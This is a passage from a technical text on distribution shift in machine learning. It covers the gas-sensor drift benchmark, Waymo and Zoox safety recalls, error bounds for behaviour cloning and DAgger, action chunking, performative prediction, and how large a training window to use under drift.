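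*AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes how researchers collected the data. They injected ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol or toluene into a 60-millilitre chamber, ran the sensors at 400 °C and logged their resistance 100 times a second. They left a five-month gap to induce contamination. The dataset contains 13,910 recordings, each reduced to 128 numbers, eight per sensor.

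The recordings are split chronologically into ten batches. Batch 1 covers the first two months, batch 5 covers month 16 and batch 10 covers month 36, according to *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026). That paper still uses the 2012 classifiers as a baseline, and its own method outperforms them.

Kim and colleagues used the dataset to test a small neural network designed for portable gas detectors. They first trained it on a random 70% of the recordings in batch 1 and tested it on the other 30%. Over five such splits, it identified the gas correctly 92.6% of the time. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, scored 100%. They then trained the network on batch 1 and tested it on the nine later batches, where its average accuracy was 38.7%. Random guessing among six gases would score about 17%.

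Training on all the batches up to a given date and testing on the next one gave a much better result, with an average accuracy of 89.0%. But these training sets were more recent, larger and more varied, so the experiment can't separate the three effects.

*Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) used another design, training on nine batches and testing on the remaining one. Accuracy on familiar gases was between 85% and 89%, compared with nearly 100% on the paper's own electronic nose. The design is a useful test of how well a classifier handles an unseen batch, but most of the training sets include recordings made after the test batch, which an engineer with a working detector would not have.

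| Study | Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Random 70% of batch 1 | Rest of batch 1 | 92.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Batch 1 | Later batches | 38.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | All earlier batches | Next batch | 89.0% |
| *Feature Space Novelty Detection* | Nine batches, including later ones | Remaining batch | 85–89% |

The sensors age from batch to batch, and *Anchor PCA* (2026) shows that the mix of gases also varies, with some gases missing from several early batches. For instance, batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene. The benchmark therefore combines sensor drift with label shift.

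However, label shift alone can't explain the drop to 38.7%. If each gas still produced the same readings, the network's accuracy on a later batch would be a weighted average of its accuracies on the individual gases. The lowest of these in batch 1 was about 46%, for acetaldehyde, which made up only 30 of the 445 recordings. Even a batch containing only acetaldehyde should have scored about 46%, so the readings for at least some gases must have changed.

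Some of that change may come from how Kim and colleagues processed the data. To remove slow drift, they subtracted each sensor's median within each batch. But the median also changes with the gas mixture, so the correction can introduce another shift. The 38.7% figure is best read as the combined effect of ageing, a different mixture and an imperfect correction.

When Kim and colleagues adapted the network using labels for 20% of the recordings in each later batch, average accuracy rose somewhat, to 47.9%. A version adapted without new labels scored 37.5%, no better than the unadapted network. Getting new labels requires a technician to expose the sensors to known gases.

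*AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* seems too generous in calling the dataset from Vergara and colleagues the only one that fully represents sensor drift in a practical setting. The data came from pure gases in a small chamber under tightly controlled conditions, whereas a detector in a factory is also exposed to changing humidity and background fumes. It may also encounter gases that are absent from its training data. *Feature Space Novelty Detection* tested this by withholding one gas at a time and checking whether the system recognised it as unfamiliar. Accuracy varied much more with the choice of gas (a standard deviation of 0.189) than with the choice of batch (0.067).

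### Why a random split flatters the model

A random split puts records from every period into both the training set and the test set. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model predicts periods it hasn't seen, which it will have to do in service.

A simple drifting sensor shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a sensor initially reads 100 for gas A and 80 for gas B. Its sensitivity falls each month by 2% of the starting value, so after $t$ months the readings are

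$$A(t) = 100\,(1 - 0.02t), \qquad B(t) = 80\,(1 - 0.02t).$$

An engineer collects equal numbers of readings for gases A and B over ten months and wants a threshold above which the model reports gas A. Over that time, readings for A fall from 100 to 80 and readings for B fall from 80 to 64. A threshold of 80 separates them, so the model scores about 100% on a random split.

Now suppose the engineer trains on the first five months and tests on the next five. In the training period, A stays above 90 and B stays at or below 80, so a natural threshold is 85, halfway between them. During the test period, A falls from 90 to 80 and spends half the time below the threshold. The software misidentifies half the A samples and none of the B samples, for an accuracy of 75%.

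Finally, the engineer deploys the threshold of 80, chosen using all ten months of data. In the following ten months, A falls from 80 to 60 and the software reports every sample as gas B. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The time-ordered test revealed a problem that the random split did not, but it still underestimated how quickly the drift would cause errors.

As in the steady pump's log, a random split of real data puts closely related recordings in both the training set and the test set, because recordings from the same session share conditions such as room temperature and the sensor's recent exposure. Engineers can prevent this by keeping each session entirely in one set. To find out how the model will handle later data, they also need to put later sessions in the test set.

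The experiments by Kim and colleagues show the same problem on a real sensor array. A random split of batch 1 covers only two months, so it can't measure the network's errors over the following 34. The error rate was about 7% on that test but about 61% on later batches.

### School buses and a software update

Robotaxis face almost every source of distribution change at once. In the United States, their failures are publicly documented because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report. A robotaxi recall often means a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive.

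These reports describe what the cars did and what the company changed, but not what was in the training data. A report can establish that a car mishandled a flooded road, for example, but it is an inference that the car failed because its training data lacked flooded roads. The software may instead have detected the flood and applied a bad rule, or the planner may have prioritised a less serious danger.

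American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, explained that its cars had sometimes stopped for a bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still extended. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo traced this to a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the stationary car was in the bus's way and prioritized clearing the way over waiting.

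If Waymo's account is right, the shift occurred inside the software. Streets and school buses had not changed, but the feature was receiving different predictions about them. The cars also recognised the buses well enough to slow or stop. A conflict between two rules therefore explains this fault better than a shortage of school buses in the training data does.

The first known event was on 22 September 2025, and police issued twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, though not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November.

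The incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, is examining cases from Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and has yet to determine their cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update.

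This is evidence that the original diagnosis was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If the update cut the rate of incidents by three-quarters, the later period was six times as long and weekly mileage stayed the same, there would be 1.5 incidents after the update for each one before it, or 60% of the total.

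Waymo also says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring, although few school buses run during the summer holidays. Comparing the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update would help show whether the remaining incidents came from the old fault or from situations the update didn't cover.

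### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which brought new operating conditions for its passenger service. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

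The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed the problem to too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. For Phoenix, it specifically reported a failure to recognise the closures, but it left both explanations open for the Bay Area. A recognition failure is consistent with the cars meeting signs and layouts unlike those in their training data, but a bug or a badly chosen confidence threshold could also cause it. Giving hazards the wrong priority is a planning fault, which could occur however many construction zones the training data contained.

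In its original report to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software and operational improvements. In the July amendment, it said it had improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one of these zones. Because Waymo made all these changes together, a later improvement in performance wouldn't show which fault had mattered more.

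The dates also show a failure of independence. Thirteen events occurred on only three days, in groups of one, five and seven. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same construction site, so seven cars in one place don't provide seven independent tests. If the groups were independent of one another, the thirteen events would give about as much information about the underlying rate as

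$$\frac{(1+5+7)^2}{1^2+5^2+7^2} = \frac{169}{75} \approx 2.3$$

independent events. An estimate of the rate that treated all thirteen as independent would therefore seem far more precise than it was.

By 29 June, every affected car had the new software, but the problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

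Waymo filed another closed-lane recall on 19 November and a separate one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers, who covered both on 30 November, put the number of vehicles at 4,488 and noted that each recall seemed to cover the whole fleet.

Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. One would expect failures in unusual circumstances if the training data lacked a few rare layouts, but such circumstances are also where two driving rules are most likely to conflict in a way that engineers never tested. The problem returned after June, so the earlier changes were insufficient, but its return is consistent with both explanations.

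The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software may have failed to retain the instruction once its sensors could no longer detect the officer. That would be a fault in how the car estimated the state of the intersection, and it could occur even if the training data included plenty of police officers. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

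### Floods and smoke

Two recalls, one related to weather and one to fire, look similar but support different conclusions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The perception system worked, so a gap in its training data is unlikely to explain the failure, which was in the car's response. Missing data could still be the cause if the planner learned from examples and had none of deep water on fast roads. But a simple rule that made the car slow down when it should have stopped would explain the event equally well.

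As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrows the deployment distribution without changing the model. It can work quickly, but only if the company can predict where the dangerous conditions will occur. Passengers also lose service in those places, as they did when Waymo withdrew from freeways.

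In the other case, an empty car run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind. It recalled all 105 affected vehicles and released new software on 15 July.

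Of these failures, this one is the most consistent with missing training data. Smoke makes familiar objects look different, and the software may not have detected the smoke. But the update enhanced an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so Zoox had already prepared for smoke in some form. The report gives no root cause, and the event could have involved unfamiliar smoke, a detection threshold that was too high, or a slow response after detection.

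The scene also had none of the cones that normally mark a closed lane, so smoke was only part of the difficulty. Emergency scenes vary greatly, and the people who manage them often improvise. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that a week before the Zoox recall, the top US auto safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

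### What the crash rates measure

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its recall record. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that when the company announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (about 92% fewer). Rivers cites the company's more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

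Such claims compare crashes per mile. The company can count its robotaxis' crashes and miles directly. The human rate is an estimate, usually from police records and surveys of how much people drive, and the choice of records can change the result considerably. A fair comparison uses the same definition of a crash for both. It also uses the same cities and types of road, because a mile on a quiet freeway carries different risks from a mile in a city centre.

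Crash reporting also differs. Human drivers often settle minor collisions without telling the police, whereas a robotaxi's sensors can record a slight bump. Without an adjustment, this makes people look safer than they are. Human figures that include crashes in snowstorms or on rural roads where the robotaxis don't operate make people look too dangerous by comparison. Comparisons of injury and serious crashes are more reliable than comparisons of all crashes, because fewer of them go unreported.

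In terms of the theory, both rates should be risks under the same distribution $P$ of driving conditions. Each is an average over situations $c$, such as a clear street, a school bus or a closed lane:

$$R_P(f) = \sum_c P(c)\,R(f \mid c).$$

A rare situation has little effect on a fleet's average crash rate, even if the cars handle it badly. Suppose construction zones account for one mile in 10,000 and a robotaxi is a hundred times more likely to crash there than elsewhere. Those zones would raise its overall crash rate by only about 1%. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to people who work on freeways.

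The crash rate excludes violations that don't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents, so neither would have worsened its crash record. But a car that passes a stopped school bus removes a safeguard for any child who steps into the road. The natural benchmark for this behaviour is how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board reviewed information about that rate before deciding on the recall, but the report to NHTSA doesn't include the numbers.

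Crash rates also become less informative when the service changes. Waymo published the pedestrian figure weeks after opening freeway rides to the public, and pedestrians are rare on freeways. A low rate of pedestrian injuries on city streets is good evidence about further driving on similar streets, but it provides almost no evidence about how the same cars will behave around a closed freeway lane.

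## Why does a learned controller change its own data?

A self-driving car can receive unfamiliar data on a road that hasn't changed, because its steering determines where its cameras will be a moment later. This is the closed loop described earlier, with a learned model choosing the command $u_k$.

### Copying a human driver

Suppose engineers record a car's camera images and the steering angle a human driver chooses at each moment, then train a model to predict the angle from the images. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning. They call the driver the expert and the resulting decision rule a policy.

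A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded images show the road from there. If a policy trained on these images steers slightly too far to the left, the car can end up half a metre off centre, in a position absent from the training data. The policy has had little chance to learn how to steer back, so another error is more likely and may take the car further out. The policy has changed which positions the car visits but not the correct steering angle for each one, so this is covariate shift caused by the policy itself. Held-out recordings of the driver can't reveal the problem, since they also show the road from the middle of the lane.

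To see how much this can matter, suppose the policy has a chance $\varepsilon = 0.001$ of a mistake at each step when it is in positions the expert would visit, and a trip lasts $H = 1{,}000$ steps. If every input came from the expert's distribution, the expected number of mistakes would be $\varepsilon H = 1$. Suppose instead that the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step is a mistake too. Step $t$ is then free of error only if all of the first $t$ steps were, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of mistakes is

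$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] = H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon} \approx 1{,}000 - 999 \times 0.632 \approx 368.$$

About 37% of trips contain no mistake, and the rest average 582 bad steps. If the car recovered from each mistake and returned to the middle of the lane after ten bad steps, the average over all trips would be only about ten.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a trip under policy $\pi$, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If $\varepsilon$ is the policy's average error rate on the expert's states, then

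$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2.$$

By the union bound, the policy departs from the expert's choices at some point in the trip with probability at most $\varepsilon H$, and a departure can add at most $H$ to the cost. The expected added cost is therefore at most $\varepsilon H^2$. For the trip above, this bound is 1,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

For a 100-step trip the bound is 10, whereas the formula for a policy that never recovers gives about 5. The bound is higher because $\varepsilon$ is only an average over the steps. A policy could have a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and none afterwards, and that mistake would ruin all 100 steps.

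### Letting the learner drive

More recordings of good driving may not help much, because they show the same positions again. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the positions the policy actually reaches:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers save the states it visits.
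3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy and go back to step 2. After enough rounds, they keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The benefit comes from measuring errors on the policy's own states. Suppose a policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on those states, and one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $u\varepsilon H$. With $u = 5$ and the earlier figures, this bound is 5.

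Every retrained policy visits slightly different states, so Ross and colleagues treated each round as a step of online learning. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data so far keeps the average loss across rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must therefore do nearly as well on the states it visits itself. The guarantee is $u\varepsilon_N H$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the best single policy's average loss on the states from all $N$ rounds. Those states are more varied than the expert's, so $\varepsilon_N$ may well be larger than 0.001. If a single error can send the car off a bridge, $u$ is close to $H$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

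Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A simple linear model steered the kart at a fixed speed from 25-by-19-pixel images. Cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because most laps were very similar. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations contained no examples of getting free.

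Falling off a track in a game is harmless, but on a real road, step 2 puts a half-trained policy in control of a car. In step 3, a person must then judge how they would have steered in situations they would normally avoid. People usually steer by reacting to the car's movement, which they can't do when labelling saved images. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, expect each such label to cost more than one from an ordinary recording.

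### Is cloning really worse on long tasks?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the belief that cloning needs far more data than DAgger when tasks are long. They analysed cloning with the log loss, $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.

Their proof concerns the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choices at any point in a trip. Until it does, the two are in identical states, so the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most this probability times $R$, the largest possible total reward for a trip. With $n$ demonstrations and $M$ candidate policies, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

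$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $H$ doesn't appear in the bound. For a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of $R$, whether a trip lasts a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. But if each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the trip.

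The quadratic bound is still correct for a given $\varepsilon$. A policy with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ departs from the expert on 63% of 1,000-step trips, but the new result shows that enough demonstrations can make this percentage small however long the trips are. If the policy departed on only 1% of trips, it would average at most ten mistakes per trip, even if it never recovered.

The result has three main conditions. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly, the expert must always choose the same action in the same state, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step, so that $M$ doesn't grow with $H$. If the expert sometimes chooses at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the horizon. If each step has separate parameters, DAgger can still do better than cloning. Under the three conditions, though,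 Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can beat a shortfall proportional to $H/n$ on every problem, even if it can ask the expert what to do and mistakes are easy to correct.

Later work has found advantages for interaction by changing one of these conditions or by counting data differently. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead of whole trips, and their version of DAgger asks the expert about only one state per round. If such a label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded one, their bounds favour the interactive method when $C$ is well below $R/u$, which would be 200 for a 1,000-step trip with $R = 1{,}000$ and $u = 5$. With half as many labels, their method matched or beat cloning on several of four simulated robots, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

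Interaction can also help when the expert is imperfect or no candidate policy matches the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives better guarantees for learning from the policy's own states when the expert is noisy, though its experiments involve arithmetic and mathematical reasoning, not machines. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that if no candidate matches the expert, learning from fixed demonstrations hits an information limit even on one-step tasks.

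### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value, unlike a button press on a game controller. If the expert steers at 3° and the policy at 3.001°, the policy has departed from the expert's choice in the sense that Foster and colleagues use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get within about $1/n$ of a continuous function yet have no chance of matching it exactly. The probability of a departure is then 1, so a bound based on that probability gives no useful guarantee.

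They also proved that small errors can grow exponentially, even in stable machines. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. For a certain family of such machines, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to roughly $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. But on at least one machine in the family, its error in use will be at least

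$$c\,\min\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, isn't given the machine's dynamics and produces a "simple" policy. A policy is simple if it is smooth, uses only the current state and has no randomness that varies with the state.

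A policy can destabilise a machine that is stable when left alone. Let $x$ be a car's distance from the centre of the lane and $u$ its steering input. A normal car follows $x_{k+1} = 0.6x_k + u_k$, and a car with its steering reversed follows $x_{k+1} = 0.6x_k - u_k$. Without any steering, both drift back to the centre. An expert uses $u = -0.5x$ in the normal car and $u = 0.5x$ in the reversed car, so in both cars the distance shrinks by 90% a step. But the normal car's rule makes the reversed car follow $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k$, so the distance grows by 10% a step. Demonstrations that stay exactly in the centre are the same for both cars, so a learner can't use them to distinguish the two rules.

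In this example, the learner could avoid trouble by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues ruled that out with a more complex construction, in which a policy that did nothing would fail to match the demonstrations.

The two results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. Foster and colleagues assume that a learner can match the expert exactly, which is realistic for buttons but not for most steering, valves and motors. The assumptions of Simchowitz and colleagues seem closer to reality for physical equipment, but their exponential bound describes the worst case, not a typical machine. In the experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions showed no loss of relative performance as the task grew longer.

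They also found that plain cloning can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But if the machine may be unstable when left alone, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations.

One possible way to avoid the problem is to round continuous actions to a finite set, such as whole degrees of steering. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) proved that the effect of rounding errors grows only polynomially with the horizon if the machine is stable and the policy is unlikely to choose noticeably different actions in two nearby states. Ordinary smoothness isn't enough to guarantee this.

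### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out some or all of it before reading the sensors again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that carrying out chunks can keep errors from growing exponentially in machines that are stable when left alone. During each chunk, the machine's own stability damps earlier errors before the policy can react to them and make them worse. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task. A robot that predicts ten actions but replans after the first doesn't get this protection.

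For machines that may be unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add small random disturbances to some of the expert's commands but record the commands the expert intended, so the data include small deviations and the expert's corrections. This method needs only one round of data collection and never puts a half-trained policy in control. However, the expert must be able to keep the machine stable, and both the machine and the expert's policy must respond smoothly.

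Compounding error is a common justification for long chunks, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes, but it may not be the whole reason they work. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunks with policies that choose one action at a time from an observation several steps old, using human demonstrations on two sets of simulated tasks, Libero and Robomimic. In the random-delay version of these policies, the age of the observation varies from step to step.

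| Tasks | Latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The percentages are success rates. On Libero-90, a fixed delay did better than chunks, so carrying out an unbroken sequence of actions can't be essential there. Old observations help partly because the robot had accumulated less error when it made them. They also help the policy copy human pauses. People often stop for a moment when they reach a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has already waited.

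A fixed delay was much less successful on Tool Hang, but random delays closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to averaging, because a policy trained to predict from observations of many different ages behaves like a group of models.

Their theory also predicts a benefit from using older observations. If the machine doesn't damp errors, the worst-case growth factor is about $2^H$ for a policy that uses the latest observation and $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for chunks or delays of $k$ steps. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to $3 \times 10^{10}$, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues get a much stronger result because they assume that the machine damps errors by itself.

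Action chunks and delays both make a controller slower to react. At five commands a second, a car that carried out ten actions between observations could take up to two seconds to begin responding to a pedestrian. The benefits in simulated manipulation tasks may therefore not carry over to driving.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A model can also change its own data without controlling a machine, if people act on its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. A model $\theta_S$ is a stable point if it has the lowest risk on the data that result from its own use:

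$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Retraining a stable model on new data gives the same model again.

Suppose an electricity network publishes a forecast $\theta$ of the next evening's peak demand, in gigawatts, and large customers use less power when the forecast is high. The average peak is $50 - b(\theta - 40)$, where $b$ measures how strongly they respond. The network retrains its model by setting each new forecast to the average peak it observed under the previous forecast. If $b = 0.5$, a forecast of 50 leads to an average peak of 45, a forecast of 45 leads to 47.5, and the forecasts settle at about 46.7. If $b = 1.2$, the forecasts go from 50 to 38, then 52.4, then 35.1, and the swings keep growing. Controllers that adjust their own parameters can become unstable through similar feedback.

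Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence. Let $b$ be the model's influence on the data, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution by at most $b$. They measure the shift by the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss function and $\beta$ the maximum rate at which its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

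$$b < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $b\beta/\gamma$. In the electricity example with squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition is $b < 1$.

Sometimes there is no stable point. Suppose the network pays factories to shut down whenever the forecast reaches 48 GW, which cuts the peak from 50 GW to 44 GW. A forecast of 50 triggers the shutdown, so the peak is 44. Retraining lowers the forecast to 44, the factories stay open and the peak returns to 50. The forecasts keep alternating between 44 and 50, even if the model is trained on more data.

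A stable forecast also may not minimize the loss. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the network publishes a forecast that demand will exceed a limit with probability $0.5 + \theta$ on hot days and $0.5 - \theta$ on mild days. On hot days, the warning leads households to cool their homes early, and the extra demand raises the true probability to $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. On mild days, the reassuring forecast has the opposite effect and lowers the true probability to $0.3 - 0.2\theta$.

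The stable point is $\theta = 0.25$. On hot days the network forecasts a 75% chance, and demand exceeds the limit 75% of the time. The average squared error is 0.1875. With $\theta = 1/3$ the error falls to about 0.183, although the network forecasts 83% on hot days and demand exceeds the limit only 77% of the time. The exaggerated warning makes the outcome easier to predict by making overloads more common, even though overloads are the outcome to avoid.

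Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution. But electricity customers buy heat pumps and install solar panels regardless of the forecast, so their response to a given forecast changes over the years. Zaichyk's *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) derives a bound that accounts for such outside changes separately from those the learner causes.

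## How well can any learner follow a drifting distribution?

When a distribution keeps drifting, old records become misleading, but the newest records alone are too few to learn from. A learner therefore has to decide how far back to look, and even the best choice leaves an error that a longer history of records can't remove.

### How much past data to use

Suppose an engineer gets one labelled record per time step and uses ERM to fit a model to the latest $w$ of them, called the window. The records are independent, but the distribution drifts, and each step can change any candidate model's risk by up to $\Delta$. The engineer wants a model that does nearly as well on the next record as the best candidate for that moment. Leaving out constants, the model's risk exceeds that candidate's by at most about

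$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + \Delta w,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the candidate set.

The term $\sqrt{d/w}$ is the sampling error, which falls as the window grows, and $\Delta w$ is the drift error. The average record in the window is about $w/2$ steps old, so a model's average risk over the window can differ from its current risk by up to $\Delta w/2$. This difference can count twice in ERM's error, because old records may make the model it chooses look better than it is and the best model look worse.

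The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\,w^{-3/2} + \Delta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With this window, the error is about $1.89\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 630 records.

| Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
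| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.032 |

With 10,000 records, the total would be at least 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. But the window doesn't have to be exactly right, since halving or doubling the best window raises the total only to about 0.21 or 0.22.

With i.i.d. data the error would shrink towards zero as the log grew, but here it stays at 0.19 whether the log holds a thousand records or a million. The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve the error. If the machine drifts at a fixed rate per hour, doubling the number of records per hour halves $\Delta$ but cuts the error by only about a fifth. Even this requires the extra records to be independent, and the steady pump's one-second readings were not.

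The result is discouraging for a single pump. A threshold rule has $d = 1$, so with weekly records and $\Delta = 0.001$, the best window is 63 weeks and the error is again 0.19. At ten failures per thousand weeks, that window contains only 0.63 failures on average.

No learner can do much better in the worst case. Over $w$ steps the distribution can move by about $\Delta w$ in either of two directions, but a learner can't reliably detect a movement smaller than about $\sqrt{d/w}$ from $w$ records. These two quantities are equal when $w$ is about $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$. The learner then can't tell which way the distribution moved, so it risks an error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the corresponding limit for a simpler task. For example, an operator estimating how often each of $k$ fault codes currently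 occurs in a plant faces a worst-case error of order $(k\Delta)^{1/3}$.

### Which changes count

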